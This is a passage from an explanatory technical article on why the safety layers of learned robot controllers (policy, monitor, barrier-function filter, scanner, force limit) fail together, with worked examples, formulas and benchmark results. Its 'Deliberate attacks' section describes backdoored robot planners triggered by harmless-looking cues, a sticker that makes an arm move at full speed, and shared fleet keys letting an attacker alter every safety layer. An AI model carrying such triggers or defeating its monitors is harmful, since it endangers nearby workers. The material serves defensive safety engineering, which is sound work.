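| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (2025) | Supervises | Gemini, exact version not given |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) | Moves the robot | Gemini, exact version not given |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026) | Supervises | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (2026) | Moves the robot | None |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (2026) | Moves the robot | Gemma |

The 2025 pair belongs to one family. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes both models as built on the latest generation of Gemini and cites the Gemini 2.5 paper. A single model card covers both and lists the same kinds of training data and the same inputs, including images from the robot's cameras. It doesn't specify whether they started from the same checkpoint. According to the card, Gemini and another model, FlexCap, wrote additional captions for the training images. If Gemini had described a crouching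 person as a sack, both models could have learned the mistake.

What the layers share is only partly known for the 2026 generation. Google DeepMind's model card for the supervisor, ER 2, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations. Neither Parada's announcement nor Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, names the base of the main VLA. The smaller VLA, which runs on the robot itself, has a different named base. Google DeepMind built it from Gemma models and technology from Gemini Robotics 1.5. But Google has said since 2024 that Gemma draws on the same research and technology as Gemini, so the two may have more in common than their names suggest. Because ER 2 calls the VLA as a tool, a developer who wants less overlap can try a VLA from another company.

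Pairing ER 2 with the on-device VLA makes supervision depend on a network connection, which the VLA itself doesn't need. If the warehouse loses internet access, every robot in the building can keep moving without supervision from ER 2. The developer has to make each robot stop or slow down when it loses contact with ER 2.

The supervisor and the physical safeguards may also fail together. Google DeepMind draws its semantic and physical protections as separate slices of Swiss cheese, but the safety measures in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* include "triggering low-level physical safety sub-systems" such as collision avoidance when needed. If collision avoidance acted only when a model triggered it, both protections would fail if the model didn't notice a person. The report's safety section does not specify whether these systems also act on their own.

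### Cameras and their calibration

To locate a person, the robot needs the exact direction in which each camera points. If a box knocks a camera 2 degrees out of line, a person 3 metres away appears about 10 centimetres from where they really are. The policy, the monitor and the filter all misplace the person in the same direction, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. The laser scanner measures distance independently of the cameras, so a program that compares where the scanner and the camera place somebody's leg could detect that the camera has moved.

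Dust, glare and darkness also affect every layer that depends on the cameras. The Robocurve tests with blurred images didn't measure the policy and the supervisor separately, so the results don't show how often both were wrong.

A layer with an added sensor may be less independent of the others than a developer hopes. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict house prices in California, leaving out a different fact about the district for each model. The errors of all the models were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was especially strong among four models that each lacked a fact of little importance, such as the number of households, but had location and income. Similarly, a monitor with an added microphone still depends on the cameras if it gets nearly all its useful information from them.

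### Computer, power, clock and network

Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four levels, from sensors, motors and power supply at the bottom to cloud services at the top. The operating system, the communication buses and the middleware (software that passes messages between programs) are between the hardware and the models. A learned policy and its monitor may share all of these even if different companies made the models.

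Suppose the warehouse robot lifts a heavy box with both arms, the battery voltage dips, and the main computer restarts. The policy, the monitor and the filter all stop running for half a minute. If the motor controllers hold the last speed they received, the arms keep moving with only the scanner and the force limit still active. If the controllers instead stop the motors when commands cease, and the brakes hold without power, the box stays where it is.

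A wrong clock can be harder to notice than a restart. Suppose the camera images are 0.1 seconds older than their time stamps indicate. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second approach each other, they are 26 centimetres closer than the software calculates. The error affects the policy, the monitor and the filter. On a congested network, a stream of video can also delay the monitor's stop request. As Negri's example of an overcrowded fleet showed, delays can grow even when no robot has a fault.

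Engineers understand these causes better than the ones in the models, because other machines have the same parts. They can put the scanner's stop on a separate safety controller with its own power and clock, and have the robot stop when the controller loses contact with the main computer.

### Specifications, updates and remote help

Suppose the specification for the warehouse robot requires it to detect people who are standing or walking. The people who collect the data record colleagues standing and walking, the monitor's developers test it on similar scenes, and the validation team bases its trials on the same requirement. The engineer who positions the scanner assumes people will be on their feet. Every team does its job correctly, but only the force limit gives any protection to a person kneeling behind a pallet. Hiring separate teams doesn't prevent this gap if they all work from the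 same specification.

The model card for the on-device VLA shows how such a gap could arise. Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on tasks in which a two-armed robot stands still, and puts risks from mobile robots outside the card's scope. If a developer installs the model on the wheeled warehouse robot and copies the card's scope into the tests for the monitor and filter, nobody will have tested the model, monitor or filter while the base is driving. To find gaps like this, a separate team could start from accident reports instead of the specification.

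A software update can introduce faults into several layers of a robot at once, and into every robot in a fleet. One package may contain a new policy, a new monitor and new settings for the filter. Buying several types of robot doesn't necessarily reduce this risk, because they may run the same model. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a single checkpoint of the VLA controls two different two-armed robots and a humanoid. The VLA also transfers skills learned on one robot to another, and it might transfer faulty behavior too.

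Operators can limit the harm from a faulty update by updating a few robots first. Suppose 100 robots each meet one dangerous situation a day, and a faulty update disables both the monitor and the filter in 1 such situation in 200. If every robot receives the update at once, the operator should expect about ten joint failures in 20 days. If only ten robots receive it, the expected number is about one. But a week's trial on ten robots has only a 30% chance of including a joint failure, so it can limit the harm without revealing the fault. Updating in stages also delays updates that fix dangerous faults.

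Robots with separate computers, batteries and sensors can still depend on the same remote-assistance centre, as the San Francisco power cut showed for driverless cars. The centre may also use the same network connection that carries the supervisor's commands. If that connection fails, a robot loses both its supervisor and the person who could have taken over from the supervisor. Each robot therefore needs a local rule for where to wait, so that it doesn't block an exit while nobody can answer.

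### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can also exploit the elements that the layers share. Feng and colleagues point out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure, and warn that assessing cybersecurity and functional safety separately can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and motors. Engineers who have listed the shared elements for a safety analysis can reuse most of that list for security, but not the failure rates, which assume that faults occur by chance.

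If the policy and the monitor use the same vision component, an image that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. An attacker with access to the shared base model may be able to look for such images without going near the robot. Separate base models make this harder but don't rule it out, since models trained on similar data can have similar weaknesses.

Tampered training data can affect several layers if a developer fine-tunes them from the same base model or on the same recordings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers built hidden behaviour into language models that plan a robot's actions. The planners worked normally until a harmless-looking command or cue appeared, then produced harmful sequences of actions. The survey covers attacks on the planning model but not on vision, so it doesn't show how often a monitor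 would have missed the same cue. In the earlier example, where recordings teach an arm to move at full speed when a sticker is in view, a monitor trained on the same recordings might accept that speed as normal.

Robots in a fleet may share a password or digital key. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of extracting the key from any particular robot. If 100 robots have different keys, the operator should expect to lose control of one robot a year. If they all have the same key, there is a 63% chance that the attacker gains access to the entire fleet within a year. The attacker may then be able to change the policy, the monitor and the filter on every robot. If the force limit can also be changed over the network, the attacker can change every layer. Requiring someone to be at the robot to change its safety settings would prevent the attacker from changing them remotely.

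### How engineers look for common causes

A dependent-failure analysis is a systematic search for whatever could make two supposedly separate parts fail together. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, requires one when a developer claims that parts are independent. The analysis covers both common causes and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail.

The analyst starts from a specific claim, for example that the scanner's stop will work when the policy and the monitor have both failed. The analyst then lists everything the layers share, including parts, power, information, surroundings and development work, and asks of each item which fault could make the layers fail together and whether it would be detected in time. The developer then removes the shared dependency, adds a way to detect the fault, or records why the remaining risk is acceptable.

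For the warehouse robot, the analysis might produce the table below. The table assumes that the monitor is a fine-tuned model, that the filter uses the cameras to measure distances but contains no learned model, and that the scanner and force limit run on a separate safety controller.

| Shared element with a fault | Policy | Monitor | Filter | Scanner's stop | Force limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
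| Training recordings | Affected | Affected | – | – | – |
| Base model | Affected | Affected | – | – | – |
| Camera calibration | Affected | Affected | Affected | – | – |
| Main computer or its clock | Affected | Affected | Affected | – | – |
| Specification that omits kneeling people | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected | – |
| Update with access to every setting | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |

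The force limit shares the least with the other layers, but it prevents only some injuries. Its separation from them also depends on who can change its settings, as the last row shows.

Analysts can overlook connections, so engineers also use fault injection, disturbing one shared element and recording which layers fail. For example, they might send the robot towards a mannequin 200 times with clean lenses and 200 times with fogged ones. Suppose that with clean lenses the monitor and the filter each fail twice, never in the same run. With fogged lenses, the monitor fails 60 times and the filter 50 times, including 45 runs in which both fail. Both layers therefore fail together in 22.5% of the fogged runs. If the lenses are fogged on 1 demand in 500, for instance when the robot leaves a cold store, fog causes about 45 joint failures per 100,000 demands. If the layers failed independently at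 their clean-lens rate of 1% each, there would be about 10.

The injection shows what fog does, but the engineers need records from the warehouse to know how often the lenses fog up. They can test the effect of development errors in a similar way, by mislabelling some recordings, retraining both models and counting the scenes that both now misjudge. Either test covers only the disturbances the engineers thought to try.

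An automated method could suggest more of them. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, one model devises attacks on a robot model, and another judges the response. The attacks include misleading instructions, altered images and obstacles that move while the robot is working. Each attack targets one model, so the method as described looks for weaknesses in the supervisor or the VLA separately. To look for common causes, engineers could give both models the same altered scene and record how often both get it wrong. The judge should preferably have a different base model from theirs, or it might miss a mistake that all three models make.

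### The beta factor

Functional-safety engineers estimate common causes with the beta factor, written *β*, which is the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. Suppose two similar channels each fail with probability *p*. The shared failures have probability *βp* and always defeat both channels. The others have probability (1 − *β*)*p* in each channel and coincide only by chance, so

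P(both fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and *β* is 5%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The second term is slightly less than 1 in a million. Both channels therefore fail together on about 5 demands in 100,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. The table adds a third channel, on the assumption that a shared failure defeats all three.

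| *β* | Both of two channels fail, per million demands | All three channels fail, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 60% | 600 | 600 |

With a *β* of 5%, the third channel prevents only one joint failure per million demands. In practice, some shared causes will leave one of the channels working, so IEC 61508-6, the standard's guidance on such calculations, halves *β* when any one of three channels is enough.

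IEC 61508-6 also provides a checklist for choosing *β*. The engineer scores the design on questions about separation, diversity, complexity, procedures, staff training and protection from the environment. For example, the checklist asks whether the channels' cables take separate routes, whether one channel uses relays and the other electronics, and whether different people maintain the channels at different times. A high score gives a low *β*, which can range from 0.5% to 5% for logic, such as a safety controller, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the parts that carry out the stop.

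### Why learned components have no established values

The values in the checklist apply to random hardware failures and are based on engineering judgment and years of experience with similar relays, valves and sensors in many plants. No comparable record exists for pairs of learned components, and each retraining produces a component with no history. The checklist has no items on training data, base models or labels, so two networks with separate cables and circuit boards could score well even if they learned from the same recordings.

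For rare failures, *β* nearly equals the correlation between the channels' errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to recognise letters and found an error correlation of 0.58 even when the networks had different images, designs and starting values. This corresponds to a *β* of about 60%, six times the highest value in the checklist. The figure comes from small networks with high error rates, so it is unsuitable for a person detector, but it gives little support for assuming 5%.

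A more basic problem is that *β* for a learned component depends on where the robot works. In the earlier example, each layer failed on 1 demand in 100, and a tenth of these failures came from people kneeling behind pallets, so *β* was 10%. If the operator moves the same robot, with the same software, to a warehouse with lower shelves, where people kneel out of sight five times as often, *β* rises to 36% and joint failures become about five times as frequent. Hardware failures also depend on conditions such as heat and vibration, but an engineer can specify limits for those more easily than for what people do.

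The formula also doesn't suit layers with very different failure rates. If the monitor misses 1 demand in 100 and 5% of those misses are counted as joint failures, both layers would fail together on 1 demand in 2,000. A safety-rated stop that fails on only 1 demand in 80,000 can't fail that often. For such a pair, it is better to estimate how often the stop fails when the monitor has already failed.

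An engineer can still use the formula to find out how much a design's safety depends on the unknown value of *β*. If the robot is acceptably safe with *β* at 60%, the exact value matters little. If it is acceptably safe only with *β* below 5%, the safety argument needs evidence that a hardware checklist cannot provide.

### What separation costs

To train the policy and the monitor on separate data, the developer has to collect more recordings or divide the existing ones. Splitting 4,000 recordings between them leaves 2,000 for each, which may make both worse. A second 100-watt computer uses 1.6 kilowatt-hours in a 16-hour day, which shortens the time between charges or requires a heavier battery. Separate sensors will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, and each disagreement may stop the robot. Other kinds of separation, such as giving each robot its own key or keeping the force limit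 out of ordinary updates, require no extra sensors or training data.

The choice is hardest for base models, because the best alternative may be less accurate. Suppose a monitor with the same base as the policy misses 2% of dangerous movements in general, but always misses those caused by a flaw in the shared base. Suppose also that a monitor with a different base misses 5%, and that its misses are unrelated to the policy's mistakes. The second monitor then protects people better if flaws in the shared base cause more than about 3% of the policy's dangerous movements. A developer could estimate that share by injecting faults into the base model and running both monitors on the policy's recorded mistakes.

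## Can a safeguard that relies on learned perception count as a separate layer?

A safety filter can correct a dangerous movement however bad the policy is, provided the filter has the right positions for the people and objects near the arm. On many robots, these positions come from cameras and a learned detector. If the detector makes mistakes in the same scenes as the policy, the filter will let dangerous movements through. Whether the filter counts as a separate layer therefore depends on which sensors and models it uses and on anything it takes from the policy.

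### How a control barrier function corrects an action

Most filters for VLAs use a control barrier function, which is a safety margin *h* of the kind described earlier, computed from the robot's state. The states with *h* ≥ 0 form the safe set. For a gripper near a worker's hand, *h* could be the distance between them minus a buffer of 10 centimetres. The filter permits an action only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

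where *α* is a positive constant. The limit on how fast the margin may shrink therefore falls to zero with the margin itself, which keeps the robot in the safe set. To find the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |*u* − *u*ₚ|² subject to ∇*h* · *u* ≥ −*αh*

Here *u*ₚ is the velocity the policy outputs, *u* is the velocity the arm will follow, and ∇*h* points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest.

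Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres from the hand, so the margin *h* is 0.10 metres, and *α* is 2 per second. The policy proposes moving at 0.5 metres per second towards the hand and 0.3 metres per second sideways. The margin may shrink by at most 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 metres per second. Sideways movement barely changes the distance at that moment, so the permitted action nearest to the proposed one is 0.2 metres per second towards the hand and the full 0.3 sideways. A twentieth of a second later, the gripper is about 0.01 metres closer, the margin is 0.09 metres and the limit is 0.18 metres per second. The margin keeps shrinking by a tenth per step, to 0.081 metres and then 0.073, without reaching zero.

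The constant *α* determines how early the filter intervenes. With *α* at 10 per second, the filter would not change this proposal until the margin had fallen to 5 centimetres, and would then have to slow the arm much more sharply.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds only if the obstacle positions are correct, the arm moves as commanded, and the motors can do whatever the condition requires.

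Suppose the camera overestimates the distance to the hand by 15 centimetres. When the gripper touches the hand, the filter still computes a distance of 15 centimetres and a margin of 5 centimetres, so it permits contact at up to 0.1 metres per second. If the detector misses the hand, the filter leaves the policy's speed of 0.5 metres per second unchanged. A slow response also uses up the margin, because an arm that takes 0.1 seconds to respond travels 5 centimetres at its old speed.

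If the worker's hand moves towards the gripper at 0.3 metres per second, the arm has to back away at 0.1 to satisfy the condition. If the hand moves at 1.6, the arm has to back away at 1.4, which is impossible for an arm with a top speed of 1 metre per second. Filters differ in what they do when no action satisfies the condition. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops the arm. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) lets the policy's original action through and logs the event, so it gives no protection in some of the most dangerous moments. A designer could also hand control to a simple fallback, as in Simplex.

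Both works acknowledge that the proof does not fully apply to the deployed robot. Park and colleagues call their margin practical, not a formal certificate. Agarwal treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result, because the deployed filter estimates shapes from images, updates the hazard's position only at intervals, and has no term for the hazard's speed.

### How well the filters work

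The filter in *VLPSA* divides the space around the robot into small cells and marks those in which the sensors detect a surface. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and rises smoothly in free space, so it can serve as *h* for all obstacles at once. To guard the whole arm, the filter applies the safety condition at several hundred points on the arm and on any object in the gripper. To keep up with moving obstacles, it uses 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cells around the task. Each update takes 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 262 milliseconds for 1-centimetre cells everywhere.

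Agarwal's filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and keeps them away from one hazard. The filter by Park and colleagues covers only the gripper, but keeps it away from every tracked object except the one the policy is reaching for.

All three works used π0.5 as the unfiltered policy and SafeLIBERO as the benchmark. SafeLIBERO simulates an arm handling objects on a table or floor with an obstacle in the way. Park and colleagues added moving obstacles, as did Agarwal.

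| Filter guards | Obstacles | Runs | Runs with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole arm and held object | Still | 1,600 | 76.9% → 8.8% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | Still | 1,600 | 83.4% → 27.0% | 15.1% → 51.7% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | Mostly moving | 3,744 | 65.6% → 27.3% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Gripper | Still | 1,600 | 82.3% → 27.4% | 15.8% → 56.8% |
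| Gripper | Moving | 800 | 76.3% → 26.9% | 21.4% → 55.8% |

The rows aren't a ranking of the filters, because the three works define a collision differently. Agarwal, for example, counts as a collision any run in which the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre, with or without contact. All three report large reductions in collisions, but even with the filter, about half the tasks are either unfinished or finished with a collision.

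In *VLPSA*, a new filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. An earlier filter that guards only the gripper reached 73.0% in the same tests. When the new filter ignored the object in the gripper, its share fell to 76.7%, so most of its advantage over the earlier filter came from guarding that object, which matters for a robot that carries boxes.

The remaining 8.8% is about 140 runs. *VLPSA* gives three causes but doesn't say how many runs each accounts for. Some obstacles never came into the sensors' view, and some objects slipped in the gripper, so the filter was guarding the wrong shape. The third cause is an artefact of the simulator. Its simplified shapes can extend beyond the visible objects, and when the arm touches them, it stops following its commanded velocity. The first two would also occur on a real robot, which would have noisy sensors as well. On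 a real Franka arm, the filter kept its margin positive while a person and a ball got in the way of the task, but *VLPSA* reports no success or collision rates for these trials.

Agarwal measured how much protection is lost through perception. In one set of runs, the arm disturbed a moving hazard 46.0% of the time without the filter and 22.4% with the filter. The rate was still 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator, so about four-fifths of the remaining collisions would probably have happened even with perfect perception. Possible reasons include the unguarded elbow and upper arm, and the approximate model of how the links move.

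The filter loses more of its benefit as position errors grow. When Agarwal shifted the filter's estimate of a stationary hazard's position by 2.5 centimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and with a shift of 5 centimetres it kept 73%. The camera knocked 2 degrees out of line in the earlier example misplaces a person 3 metres away by about 10 centimetres, twice the larger of those shifts.

A real SO-101, a small tabletop arm, touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with Agarwal's filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The policy and the filter used the same external camera, so a fault in that camera could have caused errors in both.

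### Where the obstacle positions come from

On the real arm, the map in *VLPSA* comes from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. Any solid object the sensors detect counts as an obstacle, whether or not a model recognises it. If the policy mistakes a crouching worker for cardboard, the worker's body still fills cells in the map, so the filter keeps the arm away. The filter is therefore a separate layer from the policy for errors like this one.

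The safeguard has one learned part, a detector. Because the arm has to touch the object it is picking up, the detector finds that object and clears the area around it from the map. If a worker's fingers are on the box, the cleared area may include them, so the detector can remove a person from the map even though it doesn't depend on the policy.

Agarwal's filter uses a vision-language model to name the hazard and a second learned model to find it in the image. The filter doesn't guard against anything the first model fails to name. In 6 of 624 runs, a plausible but wrong name made the filter guard against the wrong object, which the average collision rate didn't reveal. These mistakes are separate from the policy's as long as the filter's models don't share a base model or training data with the policy.

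The filter by Park and colleagues is more closely tied to the policy. A separate learned model outlines the objects and a depth camera locates them, but the filter relies on the policy to determine which object is the target and therefore not an obstacle. It identifies the target from the policy's attention, the weights a VLA's network gives to different parts of an image when it computes an action. Park and colleagues tested every attention head (a unit that computes these weights) in four runs and chose the one that concentrated most on the object the arm was supposed to approach. At each step, the filter scores each object by adding up that head's attention to it over recent images and dividing by its size in the image. If one object has a clearly higher score than the others, the filter exempts it. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle.

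Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond, so the filter can update its target at every step. With moving obstacles, its collision rate was 26.9%, compared with 70.8% for a filter that received one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. With still obstacles, where the fixed position stays correct, the attention-guided filter had the higher collision rate (27.4% against 20.8%).

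The filter can fail along with the policy, because a policy reaching for the wrong object will probably also attend to it. Suppose a worker's gloved hand is next to the box, and the policy mistakes the glove for a flap. The filter may then exempt the hand, so one error defeats both layers. The rule about a clear lead helps only if the policy's attention is divided. Park and colleagues also found that attention to the right object early in a run predicted whether the policy would succeed. When one successful run and one failed run were picked at random, the successful run had the higher attention density 89% of the time. They see this as a useful warning signal, but it also suggests that the filter's choice of target is least reliable when the policy is about to fail.

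| What goes wrong | Map from lasers and stereo cameras | Hazard named by another model | Target taken from the policy's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy swings the arm too wide on the way to the right box | Filter corrects it | Filter corrects it if the arm nears the named hazard | Filter corrects it |
| Policy mistakes a crouching worker for cardboard | Filter corrects it | Filter corrects it if the other model names the worker | Filter corrects it if the worker is among the tracked objects |
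| Policy reaches for a hand next to the box | Filter corrects it | Filter corrects it if the other model names the hand | Filter may exempt the hand |
| Fog covers the cameras' lenses | Lasers may still detect the obstacle | Filter may fail | Filter may fail |

### Correcting for errors in perception

A developer can also design the controller on the assumption that the detector will be wrong. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, did this for simulated cars that keep to a lane and follow another car. Two learned models estimate the distance to the car ahead and the car's position in the lane. A third network, trained on about 5,000 estimates paired with the true values, predicts a range of possible true states for each estimate. The controller acts on the most dangerous state in the range. If the estimated distance is 12 metres and the range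 runs from 9 to 14, the car brakes as if the distance were 9. This provably keeps the car safe if the controller would be safe with perfect perception and the true state always lies within the range.

Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With learned perception, it was unsafe in all 45 combinations with rain or fog and safe in the other nine. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and the cars took only 2.8% longer on average to finish. In the logs of the remaining 12, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state lay outside the range that the method assumes contains it.

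This probably isn't the whole explanation. On test data, the range missed the true state 8.8% of the time, so it must sometimes have missed the true state in the safe runs too. The controller also made a difference. The correction worked in all 15 unsafe combinations with one controller but in only 6 of 15 with another.

The correcting network learns from the detector's past errors and receives only the detector's estimates, not the images. It can therefore make the perception layer more cautious, but it isn't a separate layer. On the warehouse robot, such a network could widen the estimate of where a worker is standing if its training data contained similar errors. It would have little to work with if the detector didn't report the worker at all.

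### What stacked monitors add to one another

Another option is to put several monitors around one detector and reject its output if any of them detects a problem. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried this with a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the designers specified. The second compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, with those of the training images. The third checks whether values inside the detector's network resemble those that accompanied correct detections in training.

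The table gives the results for 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, as shares of all images.

| Monitors in use | Detector wrong, image accepted | Detector right, image rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Aircraft's position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Detector's internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

If the three monitors missed errors independently, together they would leave about 10.0%, close to the 10.5% observed. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another.

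The result is less encouraging because the monitors together reject 40.8% of all images, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Rejecting that many at random would leave errors in 12.0%, so the three monitors do only slightly better than chance. The first monitor rejects 20.5% of images and catches 22.8% of the errors, and the second rejects 19.1% and catches 20.3%. Only the third is clearly selective, rejecting 10.6% of images and catching 19.8% of the errors. Monitors that reject images almost at random will look independent, but this is no reason to rely on them. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

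The researchers also degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and brightness changes. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor of image properties rejected every image, while the monitor of the detector's internal values caught only about 6% of the errors. The noise apparently disturbed both the detector and the internal values this monitor depends on. Monitors that read a network's internal values, including monitors that predict a policy's failure, are therefore a poor choice as the only protection against bad images.

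Some kinds of damage got past both monitors. With a medium level of frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors together caught fewer than a third of these errors. The fogged lenses in the earlier example could have a similar effect.

### How a correction unsettles the policy

Even a filter with perfect perception can disrupt the policy by moving the arm to positions missing from the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on a real Franka arm putting a sponge in a basket or closing a drawer, with an obstacle across its usual path. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, and ran each combination 20 times.

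| | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed without a filter, with a collision every time | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Filter, usual demonstrations | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, demonstrations by varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, demonstrations of ways around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 trained on the usual demonstrations then almost never finished the task. The remedy was to vary the demonstrations while keeping their number the same. In one version, the demonstrators reached the goal by curved paths or paths offset to the left or right, with no obstacle present. In the other, they went over an obstacle or around either side of it. Even with 50 such demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 put the sponge in the basket safely in 50–60% of runs.

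Huang and colleagues also prove when added demonstrations bring the training data closer to what the filtered robot will encounter. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of states in the usual demonstrations, *p*₁ the one in the added demonstrations, and *p*ₛ the one the robot visits when a filter corrects it. TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If

TV(*p*₁, *p*ₛ) < TV(*p*₀, *p*ₛ)

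then any mixture of the usual and added demonstrations is closer to *p*ₛ than the usual ones alone. The proof doesn't show whether a given set of demonstrations meets this condition, because nobody knows *p*ₛ in advance. The experiments suggest that varied paths often do.

The filter was still needed after π0.5 was retrained on varied demonstrations. Without the filter, the retrained policy collided in 20% of sponge runs after training on varied paths, and in 35% after training on ways around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates were 50% and 65%. But the policy trained on the usual demonstrations had collided every time, so the filter would have fewer collisions to prevent with the retrained policies.

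Other filters run into the same problem. In one group of SafeLIBERO tasks, the filter in *VLPSA* reduced task success from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching. With Agarwal's five ellipsoids and a fixed hazard position, the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor success rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. A filter could avoid pushing the arm into unfamiliar positions by only slowing it along its planned path, but Huang and colleagues point out that the arm then can't get past an obstacle on that path.

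The disturbance can also affect other layers. If the filter moves the arm, a detector that raises an alarm when the policy's successive plans disagree may go off even though the policy was behaving normally.

### The case for accepting partial dependence

Developers who use learned perception in safeguards can reply that complete separation often isn't possible, since a laser scanner can't identify what it detects. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that has to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for another vehicle. Stopping for everything would make the car much less useful. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that some essential perception tasks can only be done with machine learning, but they warn against trusting its output blindly.

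On this view, a filter is worth having if it prevents harm, even if it sometimes fails together with the policy. Simulation results support this, since the three filters reduced collisions by factors of about 2.4 to 9. These reductions are still far below what a safety-rated stop has to achieve.

It is hard to decide how much credit to give the filter, because an average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a quarter of the warehouse robot's dangerous movements occur because the policy has misread a person, and the rest are clumsy swings near shelves. If the filter misses 4% of the swings but 50% of the movements caused by misreading a person, it still prevents about 84% of the total. An engineer assessing the risk to people would have to use the 50% miss rate.

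Partial dependence is easiest to accept when a separate safeguard backs up the filter. The scanner's stop can do this while the robot drives through an aisle, but not during a handover. The filter also has to allow contact with the box during a handover, and may exempt the hands holding it. The force limit may then be the only working layer that doesn't depend on learned perception.

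## What tests can show about one layer and about several together

The failure rates in the warehouse examples, such as 1 demand in 100 for the monitor, were assumptions. To find the real rates, an operator has to test the layers, and a good layer may not fail at all during a test. A simple formula shows how much the operator can infer about one layer from a run of successes. Testing several layers together takes so many trials that developers look for shortcuts, most of which depend on assumptions about how the layers fail together.

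### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a layer fails with probability *p* on each demand, and the outcomes are independent. The layer gets through *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can then ask how high *p* could be if such a run still happened 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05 ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a layer with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

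| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A safety filter that protects a mannequin in all 50 trials might therefore still fail 1 time in 17. One failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim. To show that all layers fail together on at most 1 demand in a million, they need about 3 million demands without a joint failure. A fleet that meets 100 demands a day would take 82 years to collect them.

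Researchers usually run far fewer trials. Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers on methods for controlling robot hands. Of the 89 that report experiments on a real robot, 19 don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. A robot that succeeds in all 10 trials could still have a failure rate of 26%. Abuelsamen calculates that 20 trials per policy can't reliably separate two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points, and that estimating one success rate to within 10 points takes about 100 trials. Ten trials may show that a method can work, but they provide little evidence about safety.

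### Stopping early and scoring in finer steps

Testers can sometimes reach a conclusion with fewer trials by checking the results as they come in. If they simply stop when one policy seems to be ahead, they will sometimes stop during a lucky streak. A sequential test allows for this. In the one that Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Binary Success*, the evidence that a new policy is better than an old one starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, the testers multiply the evidence by

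1 + *w*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

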